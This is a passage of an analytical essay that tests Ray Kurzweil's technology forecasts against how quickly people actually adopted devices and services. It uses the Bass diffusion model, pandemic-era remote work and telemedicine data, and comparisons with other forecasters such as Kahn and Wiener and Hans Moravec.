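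People use headsets mainly for games, and many headsets sit unused most of the time. In a 2023 survey of American teenagers by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29 percent owned a virtual reality device, but only 4 percent of those owners used it daily and 14 percent weekly. On Steam, the largest store for PC games, the share of users with a headset has mostly stayed around 2 percent since 2020. Teenage ownership alone therefore overstates how widely virtual reality has been adopted.

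Lack of money does not explain the results. From 2020 to 2025, the Meta division that develops headsets and glasses lost more than $80 billion on revenue of about $12 billion. It made the best-selling headsets so far, with nearly 20 million sold by early 2023, and prototypes such as Orion. But Meta's most popular product of this kind in 2026 was a pair of sunglasses with a camera and speakers. Apple did worse with the Vision Pro. According to indi.ca, early projections of a million sales shrank to 150,000. The lower figure turned out to be too low, but IDC still estimated only 390,000 sales for 2024.

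### Too early, or not what people want?

Display resolution is approaching the limit of normal eyesight, lag is short, and sales of glasses with displays are rising from a small base. These trends support the view that Kurzweil was right about the direction but ten or twenty years early. *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, a blog post, estimates that about half of his forecasts for 2019 will come true between 2025 and 2030 and the rest later. It attributes much of the delay to equipment that is uncomfortable to wear over the eyes and ears.

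For *The Metaverse in 2040*, Pew Research Center asked experts in 2022 whether fully immersive virtual worlds would be part of daily life for at least half a billion people by 2040, 21 years after Kurzweil's date. Of 624 respondents, 54 percent said yes. The respondents were not a random sample, and they answered within months of Facebook renaming itself Meta, when enthusiasm was unusually high.

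Other evidence suggests that many people would choose a flat screen anyway. In a 2022 study by researchers in Germany and several other countries, 16 people did their normal jobs for a week in a Quest 2 headset and for another week at an ordinary desk. The keyboard and virtual screen they used with the headset were similar to the equipment at the desk. They reported 42 percent more frustration and 48 percent more eyestrain in the headset, and rated their productivity 16 percent lower. Two more people dropped out on the first day with migraine, nausea or anxiety. Some participants grew used to the headset during the week, and a lighter and sharper one would probably do better.

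A flat screen has advantages that a better headset would not remove. Several people can watch one television together, and a cook can glance at a recipe and look away. *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, answers his example of a virtual climb of Mount Everest by objecting that people are stubbornly attached to physical reality. The objection applies less to glasses than to headsets, since glasses leave the physical world in view.

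Sales cannot yet show whether people want the product Kurzweil described, because no company has offered it. By contrast, most people chose not to use dictation even after it became fast, accurate and free. Glasses with displays make up a small share of sales partly because of price and supply. Meta's model with a display cost about twice as much as its newest camera glasses without one, and in January 2026 the company postponed the model's launch in Britain, France, Italy and Canada because it could not make enough.

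## From working technology to common use

Unlike the display glasses Kurzweil described, video calls, online courses and remote medical consultations worked for years before most people used them. In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic gave hundreds of millions of people a reason to use them within weeks.

### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often forecast adoption with a model that Frank Bass, an American professor of marketing, published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). (The odd word order is a printing error.) Bass assumed that some people buy a new product on their own initiative and others because people around them already have it. Let F be the share of eventual users who have adopted the product by time t. Then

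dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last factor, 1 − F, is the share of eventual users who have not adopted yet. The term p is the rate at which they adopt independently of others. The term qF is the rate at which they imitate earlier users, and it rises as the product spreads. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) explains that if q is larger than p, new adoptions rise to a peak and then decline. If p is larger, sales are highest at launch, as with blockbuster films.

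Starting from no users, the solution is an S-curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

Setting F to one half gives the time until half of the eventual users have adopted:

t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

When researchers fit the model to yearly sales, p typically falls between 0.01 and 0.03, and q between 0.3 and 0.5. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.4, half of the eventual users adopt within

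ln(42) / 0.41 ≈ 9.1 years

If q is 0.3, it takes 11.2 years. The gap is wider for majority use in the whole population, because some people never adopt. The last column below assumes that 60 percent of people eventually adopt. The value of p is 0.01 throughout.

| Imitation (q) | Years until half of eventual users adopt | Years until half of all people adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| 0.4 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
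| 0.3 | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.2 | 14.7 | 22.2 |

A forecaster who expects q to be 0.4 when it is really 0.3 will predict majority use more than three years too early. If only 45 percent of people would ever want the product, it will never reach majority use. Dictation may be such a product.

Kurzweil's price curves can be an input to such a forecast. In 1994 Bass and two colleagues extended the model by multiplying the rate of adoption by a factor that depends on advertising and on the percentage change in price. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, the price part of the factor is constant. For example, if each 1 percent cut in price speeds adoption by 1 percent and the price falls 30 percent a year, adoption runs 1.3 times as fast, and the 9.1 years become 7. The curve keeps its shape and ceiling, although Lilien and colleagues note that other versions of the model let the number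 of eventual users grow as the price falls. Even with a perfect price forecast, a forecaster therefore needs to know p, q and the ceiling to predict when a technology will come into common use.

While F is small, the number of users grows almost exponentially, at a rate of about q − p. This is why Kurzweil could forecast the Internet's spread in the 1980s by extending a count of connected computers. But a product that 5 percent of people will eventually use can grow just as fast in its first years as one that 95 percent will use.

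The model fits past sales well. Bass tested it on eleven kinds of consumer durables, and *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review in *Marketing Science*, describes the same pattern in many products and countries. Forecasting is harder, because researchers can estimate p and q reliably only after several years of sales, when the company has already made its main investments. Before launch, they must use values from a similar product. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts made this way are too favorable, because most of the available records come from products that succeeded.

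### How long adoption has taken

In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates of adoption lags for 15 technologies, from steamships to the Internet, in 166 countries. On average, countries began to use a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was about 120 years for steam and motor ships but about 15 for personal computers.

These lags end when a country starts to use a technology, so common use comes later. But the decline supports Kurzweil's view that adoption has been speeding up. In his 2005 book, he found that the time inventions took to reach a quarter of the American population fell from 35 years for the telephone to 7 for the World Wide Web.

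A household can start using the Web without changing much else. Factories had to change a great deal to benefit from electricity, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1900, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

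A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners crowded the machines around the shafts, often on several floors, and the shafts kept turning even when workers needed only one machine. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor, which saved some energy but left the work unchanged.

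The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then occupy a single floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and workers could stop one section without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to scrap a working factory, so most of the rebuilding happened as old plants wore out and new industries grew. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David's statistical comparison linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these smaller motors.

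Someone who had forecast the price of electricity perfectly in 1890 would still have had to guess when owners would rebuild their factories.

### Kurzweil's ten-year lag in education

Kurzweil allowed time for adoption in his 1990 book. In passages he reprinted in 2010, he pictured every child with a portable computer that had a sharp screen, a wireless connection and good teaching software. He expected a suitable computer to exist by about 2000, added education's "historical ten-year lag" in adopting computers, and concluded that it would be ubiquitous in schools by about 2010. He allowed even longer for new media technologies in general, expecting adoption to begin in the late 1990s and mature over the first half of the twenty-first century. His 1999 book gave many similar changes only ten or twenty years.

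The ten-year lag was too short. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil reported that just over a quarter of American school districts had at least a partial program to give each student a laptop. Just before the pandemic, about two-thirds of districts had a device for every middle and high school student, and 42 percent had one for every younger child, according to surveys by the trade newspaper *Education Week*. By March 2021 those figures had risen to 90 and 84 percent. Schools reached the ubiquity he had forecast about ten years late, and the final increase came within a year because school buildings had closed and Congress had provided emergency money.

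Schools got computers, but software did not become the main teacher. Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 schools would increasingly rely on software for instruction, leaving teachers to focus mainly on motivation, well-being and social skills. He rated this forecast essentially correct, though he admitted that real reliance was still a few years away. He expected simulated teachers to do most of the teaching by 2019. American public schools employed about 3.2 million teachers in 2009 and about the same number in 2022.

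Most students do not use teaching software enough for it to replace a teacher. The education writer Laurence Holt reviewed studies of several popular mathematics programs in 2024 and found that only about 5 percent of students used the programs for as long as the makers recommended. Adults behave similarly. In 2017–18 about 3 percent of the people who signed up for free online courses from Harvard and MIT completed them. One reader of *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations* objected that much of early schooling is socializing children, which requires adults and other children in the room.

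Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, may make this forecast plausible again. In a Higher Education Policy Institute survey of British undergraduates published in February 2025, 92 percent used AI in some way, up from 66 percent a year earlier. The most common use was to have it explain concepts. The students did this without waiting for their universities to redesign their courses.

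### Remote classes, work and medicine in 2020

Kurzweil also forecast that by 2009 distance learning would be commonplace, people would routinely hold meetings remotely, and doctors would widely use telemedicine. He marked all three as correct. For distance learning, he had data showing that nearly 20 percent of American college students took at least one online course in fall 2006. By fall 2009 the share was about 30 percent.

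For remote work, Kurzweil cited a survey in which 33.7 million Americans had worked remotely at least one day a month. That is a low threshold, and the Census Bureau found that only about 4 percent of workers usually worked from home in 2009. For telemedicine, he listed professional associations, products and a disaster response, but did not say what share of medical visits were remote.

In spring 2020 all of these activities grew at once.

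| Activity in the United States | 2019 | 2020 peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates taking at least one online course | 36% | 75% | just over half (2022) |
| Paid workdays at home | about 7% | about 60% | just over a quarter (2025) |
| Medicare patients with a remote visit in a given quarter | under 1% | 47% | 13% (late 2023) |

Video calling was available for years before most people had enough reason to use it. Zoom, a video meeting service, had been on sale since 2013. It grew from 10 million meeting participants a day in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, though nobody had invented a new kind of video call. These figures count a person once for each meeting they joined.

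Meetings were slow to move to video partly because an employee who joined by video while everyone else sat around a table was at a disadvantage. In 2017, a reader of *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations* complained that the people who turned up in person usually got their way. This disadvantage disappeared when everyone had to stay at home.

In October 2009 only 64 percent of American households had a broadband connection, compared with about 86 percent in 2019. If the pandemic had come ten years earlier, far fewer classes and meetings would have moved online. The shift online in 2020 therefore does not prove that the technology had been ready since 2009, and some of Kurzweil's error for 2009 came from limited technical capability.

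The pandemic also shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on one year. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told its volunteers to ignore COVID-19, and a reader remarked that the forecasts about remote learning suffered from being dated 2019 instead of 2020. A grader judging them against 2020 would have marked several true, although nothing in Kurzweil's reasoning pointed to a pandemic.

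Working from home lasted better than most of the other changes. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found that it had gone better than people expected, that the stigma had faded, and that the average worker had spent 15 hours and $561 learning and equipping themselves to do it. Going back would not have recovered that time or money. The share of workdays at home has stayed at roughly four times its 2019 level.

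Schools for children went back to classroom teaching. Between early 2020 and early 2022, American nine-year-olds' average scores fell seven points in mathematics and five in reading. The economists Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and their colleagues found larger losses where schools had stayed remote for longer. Remote teaching could deliver lessons to young children, but they learned less from them, so the technology needed more than wider adoption.

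Regulation had been the main barrier to telemedicine. Before 2020, Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid for remote visits mainly when the patient lived in a rural area and traveled to a clinic for the call. It lifted these limits in March 2020, and remote visits under Medicare rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to nearly 53 million in 2020. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors whose practices held video visits rose from 14 percent in 2018 to 70 percent in 2020.

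The use of remote visits then fell, partly because a doctor can't listen to a chest or feel an abdomen through a laptop. Kurzweil had expected doctors to examine patients remotely by touch, which is still rare. Talking therapies don't require touch, and mental health care has kept far more of its remote visits than most other kinds of medicine.

### The need for cities

In 1990 Kurzweil expected that people would need cities less once they could meet and share information from anywhere. He thought cities would spread out faster and that people would eventually be able to live anywhere and still work with anyone.

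Cities kept growing. The United Nations estimates that the urban share of the world's population rose from 43 percent in 1990 to 56 percent in 2020. Much of the growth was in poorer countries, where people moved for factory and service jobs that they couldn't do from a village.

The pandemic tested the idea in rich countries. New York City had 8.8 million residents in April 2020, lost several hundred thousand, and had recovered to about 8.5 million by mid-2024. Bloom and the economist Arjun Ramani found that people who left the centers of large American cities mostly moved to the suburbs of those cities, so Kurzweil was right that cities would spread. Most people who work partly from home still go to an office on some days, so they can live farther out but must stay within commuting distance.

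His argument also assumed that electronic contact replaces meeting in person. In 1998 the economists Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser argued that it can instead lead to more meetings, because easier contact helps people form more relationships, some of which involve meeting in person. People also live in cities for restaurants, schools and possible partners, which video calls do not provide.

### Automated roads

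Kurzweil forecast intelligent roads for 2009. On a long trip, a driver would let the car lock onto sensors in the highway and then "sit back and relax". Kurzweil later marked this forecast as wrong by about ten years. For 2019 he forecast automated driving systems on most roads. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on the Future and Cosmos blog, reported that human drivers still accounted for 99 percent of traffic.

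The forecast for 2009 had some basis, since in August 1997 engineers drove cars hands-free along 7.6 miles of freeway near San Diego, guided by magnets in the road. The US Department of Transportation withdrew its support the following year. Widespread use would have required highway agencies to equip thousands of miles of road before many cars could use them, and drivers to buy special cars before many roads were ready. The basic Bass model leaves this problem out, because it treats sales of one product as independent of sales of any other.

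Cars also last a long time. Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so even if every new car had the equipment, replacing the fleet would take about

290 / 16 ≈ 18 years

Engineers later avoided the problem by putting the sensors and computers in the car. The economist Arnold Kling argued in *Reality vs. Kurzweil’s expectations* (2017) that the technology for separate self-driving roads already existed and that "cultural drag" was holding it back. That overstated how ready the technology was, since Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020.

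Driverless cars came to city streets first, the reverse of what Kurzweil had forecast. They are still a tiny part of traffic. Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, about what Americans drive in 45 minutes.

### Forecasts that adoption does not explain

Kurzweil forecast that the ten years to 2009 would bring continuous economic expansion and prosperity, "despite occasional corrections". He marked this as correct because output had fallen in only one of those years. By his figures, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grew 9.5 percent between 1999 and 2009, but it fell 3.8 percent in the last two years. There were two recessions, and the second was the worst since the 1930s.

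Banks caused that recession by lending too much against overpriced houses and borrowing heavily to do it; slow adoption of computers was not the cause. Kurzweil had expected the growing knowledge content of products to drive an economic expansion. That content did grow, but its growth could not prevent a banking crisis.

He also forecast that the stock market would continue to bring the greatest gains, and in 2010 he claimed that shares had done better than bonds. But in the United States, bonds returned about 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2009, while the S&P 500, an index of large companies, lost about 1 percent a year even with dividends. Shares were very expensive when he made the forecast, so investors could lose money even as companies adopted every technology he described. His half-joking forecast of a trillion-dollar Microsoft came true in April 2019.

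The volunteers rated the forecasts that privacy would remain a political issue and that an underclass would persist among Kurzweil's best. Neither forecast required anything to be invented or adopted. Kurzweil measured the underclass by the official US poverty rate, which averaged 13.8 percent in the 1990s and 12.5 percent in the 2000s, and has stayed between 10 and 16 percent since the mid-1960s. He was again extending a trend, but this one was flat, so an error in timing would not have made the forecast wrong. The privacy forecast was safe because every new device that people adopted collected more data about them, so disputes could continue whichever devices succeeded.

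### Generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 it had about 800 million weekly users. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2025 and found that 55 percent had used generative AI. They put adoption of personal computers at about 20 percent three years after the first mass-market model, and adoption of the Internet at about 30 percent three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

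People could start using ChatGPT in a minute, for free, on a phone or computer they already owned. Early personal computers cost thousands of dollars and did little until their buyers learned to use them. ChatGPT's quick start came after decades of slower adoption of computers, broadband and smartphones.

AI companions, the subject of one of Kurzweil's social forecasts, spread in the same way. He wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* judged that this was not happening, although Replika, a companion app, had been available since 2017. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Most of the delay came from the programs' limited ability. Once they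 could hold a convincing conversation, many teenagers were using them within three years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy slowly, over decades. They distinguish four stages, in which researchers invent a method, developers build it into products, individuals start using those products, and organizations rearrange work around them. Each stage takes time, and they expect the last to take longest, as it did with electricity. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a program that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good accuracy, but when outside researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

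Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing ChatGPT with early computers by counting users. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, just like someone who works with it all day. They suggest that measuring intensity of use might show that generative AI has spread more slowly than personal computers did.

Surveys of work support much of this. Bick and colleagues estimated that American workers spent 5.7 percent of working hours using generative AI in August 2025. In a Gallup survey at the end of that year, 12 percent of employees used AI at work every day and about half never did. The Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of American firms were using AI in any part of their business in the winter of 2025–26. In February 2026 Barrero, Bloom and colleagues published a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but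 more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The Census figure for AI use is much lower partly because its sample includes many very small businesses.

But use at work was also growing quickly. The share of working hours had been 4.1 percent in November 2024, nine months before it reached 5.7 percent. If it followed an S-curve driven by imitation alone, with a ceiling of 100 percent, those two figures would imply a q of about 0.46 a year, and the share would reach half in

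ln(0.943 / 0.057) / 0.46 ≈ 6 years

That would be 2031. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from supplying less than 5 percent of factory power to supplying half. Two survey results are a weak basis for a forecast, and the ceiling is probably well below 100 percent, since many jobs consist largely of physical work. Still, the growth is faster than the spread of electric motors would suggest.

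Programmers have adopted AI faster than most other workers. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers exchange advice, 51 percent of professional programmers said they used AI tools every day. A programmer can start using one without waiting for the company to reorganize, and can often check the result by running the code. A hospital that wants to rely on AI for diagnosis, however, has to test it on its own patients, settle who is liable for mistakes and change what its staff do.

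Hours of use will also become a poorer measure as AI agents do more work without supervision. A person who spends ten minutes giving an agent a task that would have taken all day adds only ten minutes to the total.

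## Whether other forecasters show the same pattern

Other forecasters have also done better on computers and communications than on most other technologies. A similar gap appears in a study whose graders ignored whether anyone used the technology, so slow adoption cannot fully explain the gap.

### Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities rate each forecast on a scale from 1 (remarkable and came true) to 5 (baffling). About 45 percent of the forecasts passed, with an average rating of 2 or lower.

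Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication passed, compared with less than about half in every other field, including health, materials and defense. If the fields were equal in size, computers and communication had about eleven forecasts, so changing two verdicts would have moved its score by nearly 20 percentage points.

The judges gave their best ratings to Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The forecast about business computers concerned adoption, so Kahn and Wiener were right about some adoption as well as capability. They also had an easier deadline than Kurzweil, because a forecast for any time before 2000 counts as correct whether it came true in 1975 or 1999.

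The worst-rated forecasts failed for different reasons. Nobody learned to put people into hibernation for months. Nuclear explosives for excavation and mining partly worked, but fallout and public opposition kept them from becoming routine. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, and the United States tested the idea until 1973.

Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to rising capabilities and falling costs, trends that Kahn and Wiener could already see in 1967. That is plausible, but computing had other advantages, such as the number of companies competing in it, and a comparison of nine fields cannot separate their effects from those of the trends.

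In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that it is hard to tell how good a score of 45 percent is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were. The judges disagreed most about vaguely worded forecasts, such as a forecast of new techniques for keeping fit or learning physical skills.

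Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident, though. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. They also listed another 25 less likely innovations, with odds that Muehlhauser translates into probabilities of 17 to 83 percent. This implies that they gave each of the first 100 a better than 83 percent chance.

Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later graded Kahn and Wiener's list himself and found that 49 percent of the forecasts had clearly come true and another 25 percent had come close. Counting near misses as correct, as Kurzweil did for his own forecasts, would raise their score to 74 percent.

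### Method, horizon and subject

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested whether nine characteristics affected the accuracy of forecasts from many authors. They checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if the event happened early or late by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 1999 for 2009 would have to come true between 2006 and 2012, and one for 2019 between 2013 and 2025.

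By this rule, Kurzweil's $1,000 computer for 2009 passes. His translating telephones fail, and so does his $4,000 computer for 2019.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numbers were more accurate than those based on judgment, and that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 percent for longer ones. Kurzweil's record is ordinary in this respect, since Armstrong's volunteers gave his forecasts for 2019 lower scores than those for 2009.

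Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but a forecast's subject had no statistically significant effect on its accuracy. Perhaps forecasters used measurements more often when they wrote about computers. Experts' forecasts came true most often if the predicted date was ignored, while forecasts made with numerical methods were more accurate about timing.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, many about population, energy or the economy.

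| Method | Forecasts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time. The table may make experts look worse than they deserve, because all their forecasts came from one report, which the research organization RAND published in 1964. The forecasts based on numerical trends came from only three documents, and their success ranged from 2 of 10 about agriculture to 19 of 28 about space technology. Success may therefore depend less on the method than on who used it and what they were forecasting.

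Technology forecasts did not stand out in this sample, succeeding 37 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for population and 18 percent for the economy. A United Nations forecast of city and rural populations, which depended on where millions of people would choose to live, extended trends and got 17 of 40 predictions right. Long forecasts also did as well as ten-year ones, contrary to what Fye and colleagues had found. The rule allows a 30-year forecast nine years of error in either direction, but Fye and colleagues used the same rule, so it cannot fully explain the different result. Population changes slowly, which may have helped.

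Both studies found that events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. When Kurzweil was wrong, he nearly always forecast events too early, which suggests that he was more optimistic than most forecasters. But Mullins could measure timing errors only for forecasts of events that had happened, which were 236 of the 423 in the final analysis. Forecasts of events that never happened did not count as too early, so the other forecasters were probably more optimistic than the comparison implies.

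Some forecasters have badly underestimated adoption. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko gives the example of mobile phones. In the early 1980s, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 900,000 American subscribers in 2000, but there were more than 100 million.

### Grading technology without its users

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts that five writers, one of them a novelist, had made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They asked ten Army scientists how far each forecast had come true. A forecast counted as true if the system it described had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted the system, because an army may not buy a weapon until it expects a war.

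On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts averaged 0.76. Those about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, and those about weapons for targets in direct view scored only 0.50. A difference this large between the two groups would rarely arise by chance. The scientists judged the forecasts about two years before 2020, but by then it was clear whether most of the technologies had arrived.

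A forecast counted as correct if someone had built a working version of the technology, whether or not people adopted it, so users' preferences cannot explain why the physical technologies were harder to forecast. Kott and Perconti did not establish the reason, though lasers and vehicles face limits of power, heat and weight like those that delayed Kurzweil's display glasses.

Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 looks far better than the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts, but Kott and Perconti set an easier test. They gave partial credit, and a forecast still passed if the technology arrived ten years early.

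A project called TechCast reported doing well at forecasting adoption itself. Its experts estimated when a technology would reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries. For forecasts ten years ahead, the average error was about three years in one direction and one year in the other. This result needs an independent check because TechCast's founder published it and the project used experts' opinions to decide when a technology had reached 30 percent. Still, the forecasts named a level of adoption that someone could later measure, unlike Kurzweil's forecasts of "common" use.

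### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated computing power much as Kurzweil did, but he set himself an easier target. In 1998 Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec knew that a computer needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

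1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does, and that programmers can write equally efficient programs for the brain's other functions.

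Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated the machine at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game. But he had no separate measurement of the fraction Kasparov could apply, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

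He expected computers of this power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, or about $2,000 in 2026 dollars. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card launched at roughly that price, and its peak speed is slightly more than 100 million MIPS if one calculation counts as one instruction. A buyer still needs the rest of the computer, but the forecast is roughly on time.

Ordinary processors do much worse. A 16-core processor running at five billion cycles a second, with each core completing three instructions per cycle, reaches 240,000 MIPS, about 1/400 of the target. The graphics card is the fairer comparison, because Moravec based his estimate on image processing, which splits easily into parallel calculations. Memory is further behind. Moravec thought the brain stored about 100 million megabytes, roughly 3,000 times the working memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes.

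Moravec did better than Kurzweil on hardware partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times lower, and partly because he allowed more time. In 1999 an Apple laptop ran at about 500 MIPS, which was 17.6 doublings below his estimate. To reach it by the end of 2029, speed had to double about every 20 months, while Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 required a doubling every ten months.

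### Moravec's household robots

Moravec based his dates for robots on the same trend in computing. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, first in factories and eventually in some homes. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected human-sized robots to vacuum, dust and take out the garbage by 2010. In *Robots*, he later moved the date for robots that could do most simple chores to 2020.

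| Forecast | Moravec's date | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner that maps a home, recharges and empties itself | 2010 | Mapping models on sale from 2010, self-emptying ones from 2018 |
| Home robot with arms and programs for several tasks | 2015 | Not in common use |
| Human-sized robot for most simple chores | 2010, later 2020 | Not in common use |

He came closest with vacuum cleaners. Companies now sell about 20 million robot vacuums a year, though many still get stuck on cables and socks. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 human-shaped household robot. 1X planned to let a remote worker control it for chores it had not learned.

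A lack of computing power did not cause the delay. In 1999 Moravec thought that 1,000 MIPS, which he compared to a guppy's brain, would be enough to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar places, and that a robot for simple chores would need about 5,000, which he compared to a lizard's. By 2008 ordinary desktop computers exceeded 10,000. *Rise of the Robots*, his updated version in Scientific American that year, kept the date of 2010 but raised the guppy figure to 10,000 MIPS and the lizard figure to 20,000. Computers soon passed those figures too, but the robots still did not appear.

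Nobody could sell a robot that could tidy a kitchen, so customers had no chance to reject one. Moravec's forecast failed in predicting what skills a robot would gain from more computing power. He had no measurements like the chess programmers', so he inferred what a robot could do from the size of an animal's brain.

He had a more useful measure than MIPS, which was how long a robot could work without a serious problem. Customers for industrial robots wanted at least six months, while the best robots that planned their own routes got lost after only days of navigating office hallways. A record of how that time had grown from year to year would have been a better basis for a forecast date. The first popular robot vacuum, iRobot's Roomba of 2002, avoided route planning by wandering at random. It needed very little computing and cost about $200.

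### Forecasters who knew the products

The engineer Dan Luu, who gave Kurzweil a score of 7 percent, also graded other futurists from a Wikipedia list. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the British futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. None had a good record, so by Luu's standard Kurzweil was typical.

Luu thought that early Microsoft leaders, including Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold, its chief technology officer in the 1990s, had done far better. He found their picture of the future uncannily accurate, including their sense of which technologies would matter most. He credits their deep knowledge of the industry, the information that reached Microsoft, and their discussions with other knowledgeable people. If he is right, people who know products can predict what others will use more accurately than someone who mainly follows a price curve.

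The evidence that other forecasters show the same pattern is weak. After the futurists did badly, Luu looked for forecasters with decent records and picked them from memory, so he was unlikely to choose people with similar knowledge who had been wrong. He could not score the Microsoft group because their forecasts lacked clear dates. Microsoft's leaders could also help make their forecasts come true by deciding what the company built.

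When Gates did give dates, he made some of the same mistakes as Kurzweil. In November 2001 he predicted that the tablet PC would be the most popular kind of PC sold in America within five years, but it was still a niche product in 2006. In 2008 he said that Microsoft expected people to do more Internet searches by speech than by typing within five years. People were still typing most of their searches in 2013, although Gates knew as much about software and its buyers as almost anyone.

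Specialist knowledge might have helped Kurzweil more with hardware. Luu, who followed the chip industry's roadmaps when Kurzweil was writing, recalls that engineers widely expected Dennard scaling to end and that lecturers discussed it in undergraduate classes. Kurzweil could have learned this from chip designers.

### Separating the explanations

Moravec is the cleanest comparison because he used the same trend to forecast both computers and robots. His hardware forecast was about right, but he predicted advances in robots far too early. His optimism and choice of field were the same in both cases, so the difference in accuracy probably depends on whether he had measured what he was forecasting.

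Evidence from outside computing also suggests that having a measured trend matters more to a forecast's success than its field does. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts worked for chemicals and solar panels as well as transistors, and the United Nations forecast city populations about as well as many forecasters have predicted technology. But a long record of measurements is not enough if the trend is unstable. Economists have excellent statistics, but forecasts of the economy had the lowest success rate of any subject Mullins studied.

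It is still unclear whether knowing about users helps people forecast adoption. A fair test would give people with and without experience of selling products the same list of technologies, and ask them to predict when a given share of the population would use each one. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* recommends testing forecasting methods in advance like this, but notes that each study would take at least ten years to produce results.
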